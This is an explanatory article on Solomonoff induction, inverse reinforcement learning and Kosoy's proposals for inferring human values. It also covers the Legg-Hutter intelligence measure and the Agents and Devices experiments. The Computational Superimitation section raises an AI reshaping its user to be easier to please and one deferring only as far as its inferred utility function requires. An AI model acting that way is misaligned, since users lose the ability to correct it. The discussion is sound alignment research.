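# Solomonoff Induction and Learning Human Values from Little Prior Knowledge

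## Predicting with every program, and inferring goals from actions

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and drops a program once its output disagrees with the data. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and theorists still use it as a standard for judging practical methods, although no computer can carry it out. Inverse reinforcement learning is a more practical set of techniques for inferring the goals that would explain an agent's behaviour.

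Some researchers who want artificial intelligence to act on human values hope to combine Solomonoff induction with methods for inferring goals from actions. They want a method about as general as Solomonoff's, but fast enough to run, that could learn what people care about by observing them, with almost no built-in knowledge of people.

### Programs as hypotheses

The method begins with a reference machine, which is a universal computer (one that can run any program another computer can run) and its binary programming language. The data are a string of bits, x. Any program that prints bits is a hypothesis, and it fits the data if its output begins with x.

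Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive each program's starting weight from a rule of indifference. Suppose that some program of at most ℓ bits produced the data, and give every bit string of length ℓ the same probability, 2^(−ℓ). Padding a k-bit program with ℓ − k arbitrary bits doesn't change what it does, so 2^(ℓ−k) of these strings are padded copies of it. Together the copies have probability 2^(ℓ−k) × 2^(−ℓ) = 2^(−k). A program's weight therefore depends only on its own length, and every additional bit halves it. A preference for simple explanations follows from treating all strings of length ℓ alike. The weight 2^(−k) is also the chance that, if a fair coin supplies the machine's input, the first k flips spell out that program.

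Adding up the weights of the programs that fit gives the universal probability of the data:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would no longer print x if their last bits were removed, so that padded copies are not counted again. M(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when its input is random bits. The probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with the universal prior as the starting weights before any data. Each program either prints the data or doesn't, so updating means removing the programs that don't and rescaling the weights of the rest.

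The table below gives a small example of the arithmetic. The program lengths are for an invented reference machine, and the table omits the infinitely many other programs a real calculation would include.

| Program | Length (bits) | Starting weight | Share before data | Share after 0101 | Share after 01010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 | 1/8 | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 5 | 1/32 | 19% | 73% | 89% |
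| Repeat 01011 forever | 7 | 1/128 | 5% | 18% | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 0 forever | 8 | 1/256 | 2% | 9% | 11% |

The shortest program starts with the most weight, but the second bit of the data eliminates it. Three programs survive the string 0101, with a combined weight of 11/256. Two of them continue with a 0, and their weights sum to 9/256, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 9/11, or about 82%. If the next bit is a 0, the program that repeats 01011 is eliminated, and the program that alternates 0 and 1 rises to 8/9 of the remaining weight. The eight-bit program keeps the other 1/9, because its length reduces its share but only a wrong output can eliminate it. If the sixth bit were another 0, it would be the only program left.

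Data about people are noisy, so a hypothesis about them will usually give probabilities instead of a fixed string. Solomonoff induction can handle such hypotheses by mixing all computable probability distributions (strictly, a slightly wider class), each with a weight that halves for every additional bit in its shortest description. Rathmanner and Hutter report that this mixture agrees with M up to a constant factor.

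### How fast the predictions improve

The guarantee for Solomonoff induction uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine. A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, while a random thousand-digit number has no description much shorter than itself. For a probability distribution μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ.

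Suppose that a program of K bits generates the data. It never drops out, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K), however long x becomes. But M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the method assigned to each bit as it arrived. A product that stays above a fixed floor can contain only a limited number of factors well below 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1 − a is never more than −ln a, gives

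Σ (1 − M(next bit | earlier bits)) ≤ K ln 2,

where the sum runs over the whole infinite sequence and each term is the amount by which the method fell short of certainty about the correct bit. In the example above, alternation takes five bits, so the total shortfall can never pass 5 × 0.693, or about 3.5. The four-program mixture does better than that. It loses 0.74 at the second bit, 0.18 at the fifth and 0.11 at the sixth, and nothing afterwards.

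According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff's own bound, which also covers random sources, came 14 years after his original proposal. If a computable distribution μ generates the data, the expected squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities sum to less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant over all time. The bound requires only that the source be computable, so nobody has to know in advance whether the bits encode weather, text or shopping.

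Arbital's explanatory article *Solomonoff induction* applies the result to people. The mixture contains an exact copy of the reader, at a very low weight because a person takes so many bits to describe. Solomonoff induction therefore makes only a bounded amount of error relative to that copy, or to any other computable way of predicting. For learning human values, the method's most attractive feature is probably that its hypotheses already include a complete model of a human being, without anyone having to design it using psychology.

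The bound on total error is large when the source is complex, but the bound on future error can shrink as data comes in. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a source that repeats one image of about a million bits. The bound on total error is on the order of a million. After the image has appeared once, the bound on future error depends only on how many more bits it takes to describe the source given the data so far. That number is tiny, because the rest of the source can be described as copies of the image. The same logic applies to a person, though a person is a less repetitive source. The bound does not limit when errors occur. A source can follow a simple pattern for a very long time and then switch to a complicated one, and the method may make many of its errors after the switch.

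### The choice of machine, and why nobody can run the method

All these lengths depend on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem guarantees that, for any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that every string's complexity on U is within c of its complexity on V. The proof uses an interpreter for V's language that runs on U. Any program for V runs on U with this interpreter attached in front, so complexity on U exceeds complexity on V by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction. A 1,000-bit interpreter would add at most about 693 to the error bound.

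The constant does not depend on the data, so a predictor converges on the truth whichever universal machine it uses. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machine. For any string, some universal machine has a one-bit program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as contrived and call the matter a philosophical nuisance, but concede that there is no rigorous definition of a "natural" one. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts more emphasis on the fact that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large. The choice seems harmless when data is unlimited, but much less so when the predictor has only a limited record of human behaviour to learn from.

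A harder limit is that M is not computable. One can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one finishes printing x. The total climbs towards M(x). But some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others never print anything, and no general procedure can distinguish the two. So nobody can know how close the total is to M(x).

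Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof that no program can compute M. If one did, another program could use it to generate a sequence by writing a 0 whenever M gives a 1 more than an even chance, and a 1 otherwise. M would then give each bit a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the first t bits would be at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But the program generating the sequence has a fixed positive weight in the mixture, and M's probability for its output can never fall below that weight. These two bounds contradict each other, so no program computes M.

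The predictions are "limit computable", meaning that an algorithm can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer, and this answer will eventually be close to right, but the user can never tell whether the algorithm has run for long enough. Using the idea therefore requires a tractable substitute, one whose time and memory requirements grow slowly enough to be practical, and every such substitute lacks some of the ideal's strengths. Rathmanner and Hutter quote Solomonoff's view that the ideal could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems.

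### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to earn reward. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a car's position and speed, and takes an action, such as turning the wheel. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action and represents the agent's goals. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of present and future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy.

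This works well when someone can write down the reward. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has such a simple formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reverses the problem by defining the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The paper also identifies the main difficulty, degeneracy, which means that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For instance, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal.

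Economists had been working on nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields developed almost the same mathematics. The largest published application of the method they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate route preferences with a 360-million-parameter model. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

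Real people do not behave optimally, so the observer needs a planner that allows for lapses. The usual choice is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard model. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the immediate reward and the rewards that the agent can expect afterwards. The probability of the action is then

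P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. An action's probability rises exponentially with its value, relative to the alternatives. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the agent approaches perfect optimisation. For a single choice with no later consequences, Q is simply the reward, a form that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces to work by Luce in 1959.

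*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Suppose that the only alternative is tuna, that β is 1, and that an observer considers two hypotheses equally likely: Ben values tuna at 2 and anchovies at 0, or the reverse. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, a shopper who prefers tuna takes it with probability 7.39/8.39, or 88%, and takes anchovies with probability 12%. (With β at 3, he would take anchovies only about once in 400 trips.) Ben's choice therefore raises the observer's probability that he prefers anchovies from 50% to 88%. Three cans of anchovies on three trips would give odds of 7.39 cubed, roughly 400 to 1. Two cans of anchovies and one of tuna would bring the probability back to 88%, because the tuna cancels one can of anchovies.

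Doubling β and halving the gap in value leaves all of these probabilities unchanged, so an observer who sees only choices like Ben's cannot tell whether a shopper is careful and has a mild preference or is careless and has a strong one.

Rawat and Rust explain that the formula also permits different accounts of where the randomness comes from. Economists generally assume that Ben always takes what he most wants, and that his choices look random because the observer cannot see everything that matters to him, such as tonight's recipe. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2007, treats the same randomness as a failure to optimise. Both accounts predict the same frequencies, but a tuna-lover who comes home with anchovies got what he wanted on the first account and made a mistake on the second.

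### Predicting a person and saying what the person values

An observer can forecast Ben's shopping without knowing which account of the noise is right, but might need to know this to decide what to buy for him. In de Font-Reaulx's own use of the example, Ben's choice likewise has two explanations that fit equally well. Either he wants anchovies, or he wants tuna and believes that the can contains tuna. If the purchase is equally probable under both explanations, it isn't evidence for one over the other, and the observer needs other information, such as that Ben hates anchovies.

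A model can predict a person's actions accurately and still be wrong about what the person values. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal could reach 100%, but a small error elsewhere in it might lower its accuracy below 99%, and a procedure that selects for accuracy would then choose the model with the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans concede that observing behaviour in finer detail might reveal the mistake, since people working towards a goal act differently from people enjoying themselves. They are not confident that it would, and point to language modelling, where for a long time crude statistical models predicted better than models built on linguists'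 theories of grammar.

Rawat and Rust give a starker example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under noisy rationality, this reward function reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the person's actual aims. It only restates the behaviour, with the person's long-term goals built into the reward for each action. More generally, one can add to any reward function a bonus for entering certain states and an equivalent penalty for leaving them without changing the behaviour.

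Such reward functions can predict different behaviour once actions begin to have different consequences, even if they agreed on everything before. This is why economists care about preferences. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, but the tax has varied too little over time to show directly what a lower one would do. One group therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. This method relies on assumptions to pick out the true reward function from the equivalent ones. Rawat and Rust warn that if those assumptions are wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict behaviour in the new situation wrongly.

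A perfect predictor would very likely solve some of this. Given enough data of the right kind, Solomonoff induction would forecast Ben's behaviour in unfamiliar shops and under new taxes, because it would have found programs that capture whatever produces his choices. But its output is a probability for the next bits. Nothing in the programs or in the definition of M marks which parts represent what Ben wants and which represent his mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning does represent values separately, as a reward function, but only because the researcher has put in a planner by hand. People also have values they never get to act on. De Font-Reaulx, for example, would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. As Steinhardt and Evans stress, no one observes values directly, so an error about them does not show up in the next data point as a failed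 forecast does.

Researchers disagree about whether a tractable method in the spirit of Solomonoff induction could infer what people value from what they do, with very little built-in knowledge of people, or whether that inference needs a data-driven science of people regardless. Proponents of a universal method hold that finding an agent's values is a general problem, much like finding a physical law, so one mathematical specification should work for humans and any other agent, with observation supplying the rest. Others expect the knowledge to come from systems that learn values from very large records of what people write, choose and approve of, without waiting for an ideal method. A third group argues that even unlimited powers of inference would not determine which parts of behaviour express values and which are mistakes, so researchers must study human choices, judgements and brains,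 and build and test a model of people, whether or not a universal method ever arrives.

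## The case for a universal method that infers the values of any agent

Probably the most detailed case for a universal method comes from Vanessa Kosoy, in an online discussion with fellow AI alignment researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano. Kosoy had proposed a machine that would observe a person, infer their utility function (here, a score for whole histories of the world) and act on it. Taylor doubted that this would work. Because people make mistakes, the machine would have to model human imperfections as well as rational choice, and she expected that to take a huge amount of work closer to psychology than to decision theory. Kosoy replied that the machine could do that psychological work itself.

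### Learning the values of an alien species

Kosoy's argument starts with a species of intelligent aliens, which she calls the Zerg. Their values and cognitive biases differ from ours, and they cooperate fully with anyone who wants to study them. Kosoy thinks that if thousands of brilliant people studied the Zerg for many generations, they would probably come to understand the Zerg's values satisfactorily. They could then repeat the work with a second species and a third, and by then it would resemble physics, in which scientists infer general laws from observations of nature. Solomonoff induction specifies that kind of inference mathematically, in a form that a machine could in principle follow. Kosoy concludes that a similar specification probably exists for discovering the values of any agent.

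This is also her answer to Taylor. If researchers can state what would count as success in the psychology, a programmer can make that criterion part of the machine's goal and leave the research to the machine, so nobody would have to list human biases in advance.

The alternative is that only a Zerg could ever understand Zerg values. Kosoy finds this implausible because it resembles the view that minds lie outside the physical world. It also seems to imply that no person can understand another person's values, even roughly. She needs only a rough understanding, accurate enough that a powerful machine acting on the inferred values would produce a future people would welcome.

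Christiano found the comparison with Solomonoff induction strange. He was already willing to assume very powerful inference, and wanted to know what problem Kosoy would apply it to. She explained that she was drawing an analogy, not proposing to "just apply Solomonoff induction". Inferring physical law from observation was once an intuitive process that nobody could define, and Solomonoff induction gave a rigorous model of it. "Human values" is still a vague idea, and she expected to be able to define it rigorously too. The definition might not be perfectly precise, since even Solomonoff induction depends on a choice of reference machine, but she expected all reasonable choices to give similar answers.

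The analogy seems weakest where the investigators decide that they have succeeded. Taylor objected that no feedback would reveal a mistake about values, so the investigators would presumably have to rely on their own experience of wanting things and failing to get them. The analogy holds if that experience reflects a short general principle about agents, which someone could write down. But if it reflects many particular facts about human psychology, the investigators are relying on a lot of prior knowledge that the machine would also need. Kosoy bets on the short principle. In a later discussion, she called "agents" and "values" natural concepts because, she argued, a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated minds work at all.

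### Scoring goals by the intelligence they imply

She proposed taking each possible utility function, scoring how intelligent the observed agent would be if that function were its goal, and choosing the function with the highest score. For example, someone who walks to the kitchen, opens the fridge and pours a glass of milk would score much higher if the goal was to get a drink than if it was to reach the garden.

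This requires a measure of intelligence that applies to any agent. The best-known candidate is the one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an environment is a computable rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far, and the total reward it pays out can never exceed 1. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

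Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect in μ. The weights 2^(−K(μ)), based on Kolmogorov complexity, are those of Solomonoff induction, applied to worlds that respond to an agent's actions.

One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a playground slide. At step k, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb, for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down at step k+1 and receives 2^(−k−1). Over two steps, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest forever. A planner therefore scores higher here, and the difference has a large weight in the overall score because the environment has a short description. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low overall because it does well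 in only one fairly complex environment. The top score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which predicts by Solomonoff induction and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Both AIXI and the measure are uncomputable.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) identifies two weaknesses in the measure. It depends on the reference machine, and an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, though almost all environments are more complex than that. Kosoy considers the first weakness severe. She points out that on some reference machines, AIXI would repeat one action forever because it would predict that any other action leads to an inescapable hell.

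Using the measure to infer values raises another problem. Legg and Hutter's environments include rewards, but someone observing a human has to infer the utility function. If the observer looks for the function on which the person does best, the degenerate solutions familiar from inverse reinforcement learning would score perfectly. One assigns maximum utility to every possible history, and another assigns it only to doing exactly what the person did.

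Kosoy's later measure, which she calls the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, rules out both. She described it in 2023 as part of a research programme on the mathematics of agents. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since no single pair need attain it.) U is a candidate utility function. M is a universal machine, whose Solomonoff prior stands for the agent's beliefs about the world before it has seen anything. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe the two together. The score is therefore the length of the shortest program that would serve the goal at least as well as the agent does, minus the length of the description of the goal and beliefs. It is high when a short statement of what an agent wants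 and believes accounts for behaviour that would otherwise take a long program to produce.

If the utility function gives everything the maximum utility, a trivial program does as well as the agent, so the first term and the score are both close to zero. If it rewards only the agent's actual behaviour, the first term is large, but describing the function takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour, which cancels the first term. Changing the reference machine used to count the bits changes g by at most a constant. To infer an agent's values, the observer would take the utility functions with the highest or nearly the highest scores. Kosoy conjectured that for an ideal agent with known beliefs these functions would be nearly identical, although her first formulation turned out to be false.

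Counting only program length causes a further problem, because a program for exhaustive search is short. Suppose that describing a game and the aim of winning it takes 1,000 bits, and that an agent plays perfectly. A program that contains the rules and an instruction to examine every line of play is barely longer than 1,000 bits, so this goal gives the agent a score close to zero. Kosoy acknowledges the problem and regards the version above as a toy model. A realistic version would also charge for computation. She has proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so that searching through n-bit strings costs about as much as writing n bits into the program. If perfect play requires a search through 2^200 positions, the cheapest perfect player then costs about 1,200 bits, and the score is about 200. (Her current plan is to use what she calls a frugal universal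 prior, which also takes the cost of computation into account.)

### From a score to an assistant

Kosoy first called her plan for using the measure Physicalist Superimitation and later renamed it Computational Superimitation. Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals more effectively, for instance by running computations that agent could not. "Physicalist" refers to how the AI finds the agent.

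In standard models of learning, an AI's hypotheses describe what its own sensors will report. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to Filan that this can lead to absurd hypotheses. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. If the AI describes everything in terms of pixels, "physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then its constants change" is only slightly longer than "physics works normally". A physicist would give the longer hypothesis almost no credence, because a towel on a camera is not a special event for the universe. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, has the AI describe the universe from a bird's-eye view instead. The AI then searches each hypothetical universe for places where its own source code is running, and checks whether the inputs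 there match what it has observed.

The same mathematics is supposed to show which other programs a universe is running. The AI would apply the agency measure to these programs to find the agents and their utility functions. Because the AI works with programs, it can in principle consider what a person would have done in situations that never arose.

The AI would then have to work out which agent is its user. Kosoy imagines it starting up in a room with one person, who reads everything it writes on a screen while it watches through a camera. No other agent would have such a close causal connection with the AI so early. The AI would infer the person's values from the time before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the person into someone easier to please. *PreDCA*, another researcher's overview of an earlier version of the plan, describes the last step as choosing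 policies that maximise the user's utility function.

That earlier version needed some knowledge of people, though perhaps very little compared with a full psychology. It required the AI to sort the agents that preceded it into humans, harmless others (such as animals) and malign ones. Kosoy suggested doing this with a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and said a good enough classifier would need input from outside computer science.

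She also points out a difficulty with imperfect agents. The observer could presumably identify a utility function almost exactly only if the agent's score was extremely high, but a machine could do little to help an agent already so close to optimal. People are far from optimal, and errors in inferring their values might cancel out whatever the machine gained by pursuing those values more effectively.

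*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises another worry, that the plan would permanently affect the future by fixing one formal account of agency and preference, even though a user's utility function would probably favour leaving many decisions to future generations. According to the critique, Kosoy thinks that some such commitment is inevitable and wants to find the best one. Her own list of the plan's weaknesses includes the related point that an AI confident in its inference would defer to its users only as far as the inferred utility function required.

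### Mistakes that come from false beliefs

People often act on false beliefs, and an observer who ignored this would infer the wrong values from their actions. Kosoy models human irrationality as limited computing power combined with poor starting assumptions about questions that more thinking would settle. Her main example is a patient choosing between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one.

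The patient wants to take whichever kind of pill works. Taking that kind is worth 1, and taking the other is worth 0. The patient is at first 90% sure that homeopathy works, then learns that a controlled trial favoured the conventional pill. Without time to think, the patient doesn't connect the trial with what works. The homeopathic pill therefore has an expected value of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the conventional pill, and the patient takes the homeopathic one. With time to think, the patient realises that such trials show what works, and takes the conventional pill.

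Suppose the patient has time to think on one occasion in twenty, and so takes nineteen homeopathic pills for every conventional one. An observer who uses the formula for noisy rationality with β = 1, and assumes the patient knows which pill works, will infer that the patient assigns the homeopathic pill ln 19, or about 2.9, more utility than the conventional one. An observer using Kosoy's model can instead explain all twenty choices by a wish to get well, a mistaken starting belief and occasional time to think. The utility function inferred this way favours the conventional pill, even though the patient rarely takes it.

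She applies the same idea to disputed concepts. Suppose the Zerg hold red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent, but disagree about blue cubes. If, with enough time to deliberate, they would conclude that blue cubes belong with the red ones, an observer who could predict this should already count blue cubes as something they value.

In the pill example, the inference depends on the one occasion in twenty when the patient has time to think. If the patient were always hurried, a simple liking for homeopathy would explain the record just as well. Even with that occasion included, the observer might conclude that the patient likes homeopathy when hurried and conventional medicine when calm. Kosoy accepts that inferring a utility function and starting beliefs together makes it easier to fit the data with the wrong pair. She expects the right mathematics to strike a balance, because human values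 seem to her a natural description of humans, even for an outsider who has never watched anyone deliberate at length. The pill example does little to support this expectation, since Kosoy chose the patient's values and beliefs herself.

### Whether people have fixed preferences to find

Christiano objected to the search itself. He did not think any map from states of affairs to how much he liked them would represent even his own behaviour well. A person might consist of several interacting processes with different goals. Preferences might change over time or depend on the available options. People also have preferences about their preferences, and when these conflict, the outcome can depend on the order in which the person thinks things through. He expected the truth to be messier than any of these models.

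Kosoy replied that if people did not have real values that they pursue imperfectly, it would be hard to say what makes any choice right or wrong. People call certain patterns of behaviour biases because they regard them as mistakes. Someone who notices a bias usually thinks "it was stupid of me to do X", seldom "I don't know what I want". She concluded that the right standard for judging decisions is probably the expected value of some utility function, and that it must be possible to infer this function from human behaviour, because otherwise values would have to exist outside the physical universe.

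I think this establishes less than she needs. A person can make real mistakes by a standard that is vague or covers only some choices, and such a standard might exist in the physical world without being a single utility function. Christiano granted that some utility functions would give results people would be happy with, but he doubted that maximising an intelligence score would find one.

He gave the example of a committee. What a committee wants seems to be the outcome of bargaining among its members, and he did not see how asking which preferences the committee satisfies most effectively would identify that outcome. Kosoy had a mathematical answer for committees that bargain well. If no other available policy would make one member better off without making another worse off, the committee's choice maximises some weighted average of the members' utility functions, so an observer can treat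 the committee as one agent.

Suppose a committee of two has three options. The first is worth 3 to Ann and 0 to Bob, the second is worth 2 to each of them, and the third is worth 0 to Ann and 3 to Bob. They choose the second. With a weight of c on Ann and 1 − c on Bob, the three options score 3c, 2 and 3(1 − c), so the choice is optimal for any c between 1/3 and 2/3. More complicated decisions would usually narrow the range, and Kosoy suggests choosing a function near the middle of the remaining range. She cautions that a bargain struck over the options available today may differ from the one the members would strike over the much larger set open to a superintelligent machine.

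Christiano pointed out that almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise. The only way he could see to infer the right bargain from a committee's decisions was to work out how its members would deliberate and follow that process to its end. This was close to his own proposal, which requires only predictions of what people would conclude after long reflection, not a general theory of agents. Kosoy saw no difference in principle between an imperfect committee and an imperfect person, and offered the homeopathy example as a model of both. She argued that inferring values properly would recover the results of long deliberation without anyone having to specify the conditions for it.

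The two positions had become quite similar by then. Both relied on predicting how people would think if they had more time, but they differed on whether a universal definition of agency would help find the answer.

Other researchers have since developed Christiano's objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls approaches that treat preferences as basic "preferentist" and challenges, among other assumptions, the idea that a utility or reward function models human decisions well. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, cite extensive evidence that people form preferences in layers, change them, and construct them partly through interaction, including with adaptive technology. If so, a machine that tried to discover someone's values might shape them. Kosoy partly guards against this by using only the period before the AI's influence, but that would hold people to the values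 they had when the machine was switched on, except where the inferred utility function itself allowed for change.

Kosoy returned to the objection in 2023. She argues that treating people as agents with values is a useful approximation, like the sun's centre of mass. Nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun, so it has no exact centre of mass, yet astronomers use the concept without difficulty. Anyone who asks whether an AI is safe or good has already adopted the approximation, since those words only make sense if people have something at stake. If people turn out to be collections of agents, she would extend the theory. She thinks the only way to settle whether that is necessary is to develop the theory and compare it with cognitive science.

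### A small version that runs

Nobody can compute Kosoy's measure. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) notes that doing so would require a search over every utility function and every universal machine. In her discussion with Christiano, Kosoy suggested training a practical substitute. Programmers would create artificial agents with randomly chosen utility functions, train an algorithm to recover those functions, and then apply it to a human. Christiano thought this relied on strong assumptions about transferring skills from one task to another. A real human's utility function would be far too complex to compute with, and would differ from the training examples in other ways.

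In *Agents and Devices* (2018), the DeepMind researchers Orseau, McGill and Legg built something loosely similar for a very small world. They turned an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. The idea is that an observer can explain a system mechanically, by how it responds to each input, or can treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to explain mechanically, while a program that plays the board game Go is easier to explain by saying that it wants to win.

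Their observer combines two mixtures of hypotheses. The device mixture contains rules that map the history of inputs and outputs to a probability for the next output. The agent mixture contains policies that pursue a goal, with some rate of error. Write D for the probability that the device mixture gives to the observed actions, and A for the probability that the agent mixture gives them. With equal starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

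P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D).

The same calculation gives a probability for each goal, so the observer learns whether the system has a goal and what that goal probably is.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's action depends only on its last move and the type of cell in front of it. With four possible last moves and six types of cell, there are 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible deterministic devices. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the observer averages over all values of ε.

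Suppose the triangle makes ten moves in a straight line through empty cells, and each is the only best move towards the magenta balloon and a wrong move for every other balloon. Averaging over ε gives these moves a probability of 1/11 if magenta is the goal. Magenta starts with a weight of 1/4, so A is about 1/44. The device mixture has to learn from the moves that the triangle keeps going straight. It gives the first move a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, and the product is 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%.

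The table shows the published results. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the whole path. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
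| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, about 110 billion to 1 |
| Sets off for one balloon, then turns to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The path to the blue balloon is encouraging for the universal approach. The triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed, and the observer still recognised an agent pursuing a goal badly. For the path with a change of target, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent mixture that allows goals to change. The observer became certain that the target was the green balloon only after the triangle had entered the middle corridor. If goals could not change, the agent score was 92.14, and the device explanation would have been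 favoured by about a trillion to 1. The result for this path therefore depended on the researchers' assumption that an agent's goal can change.

They also supplied the map, the four goals and the form of the errors. The wall-following triangle counted as a device partly because "stay away from walls" was not one of the possible goals. When the moves were random, both explanations did worse than assuming that all four directions are equally likely, which would have scored 138.63.

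Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version, but did not run it. It would use Solomonoff's mixture for devices and a Solomonoff prior over reward functions for agents, which they call "inverting" AIXI. The distinction between agents and devices is less clear in this version, because the interpreter argument behind the invariance theorem shows that the agent explanation can be shorter than the best device explanation by at most a constant. A prior that also penalises computing time avoids this, but then almost everything might look like an agent, because the agent mixture is not penalised for the time its planning takes. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. No general principle determines the size of this correction, and it could affect which systems count as agents.

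Later measures are easier to compute. Xu and Rivera compare how likely a policy is to result from optimising a random reward function with how likely it is to arise by chance, and they train a classifier to estimate the ratio. On 10,000 random decision problems with ten states each, the most informative sign was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that score behaviour against a known utility function or a class of them. These measures can show that a system is pursuing something, but using them to find out what a person values would still require someone to supply a class of utility functions that includes the right one.

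### Many valid readings of one system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider an observer with no such restrictions. This observer knows exactly how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and wants to find every combination of goal and beliefs that makes this behaviour optimal. The goal is some event, and the system acts to maximise the probability that the event happens at least once. The beliefs describe an environment, which need not resemble the real one.

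They find that every system has at least one such interpretation. If the system's behaviour is deterministic, it also has an interpretation on which no other behaviour would be optimal. The theorist can construct one by attributing to the system the belief that it will lose all chance of success as soon as it does anything other than what it actually does. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, and cite *Agents and Devices* as an example. The mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

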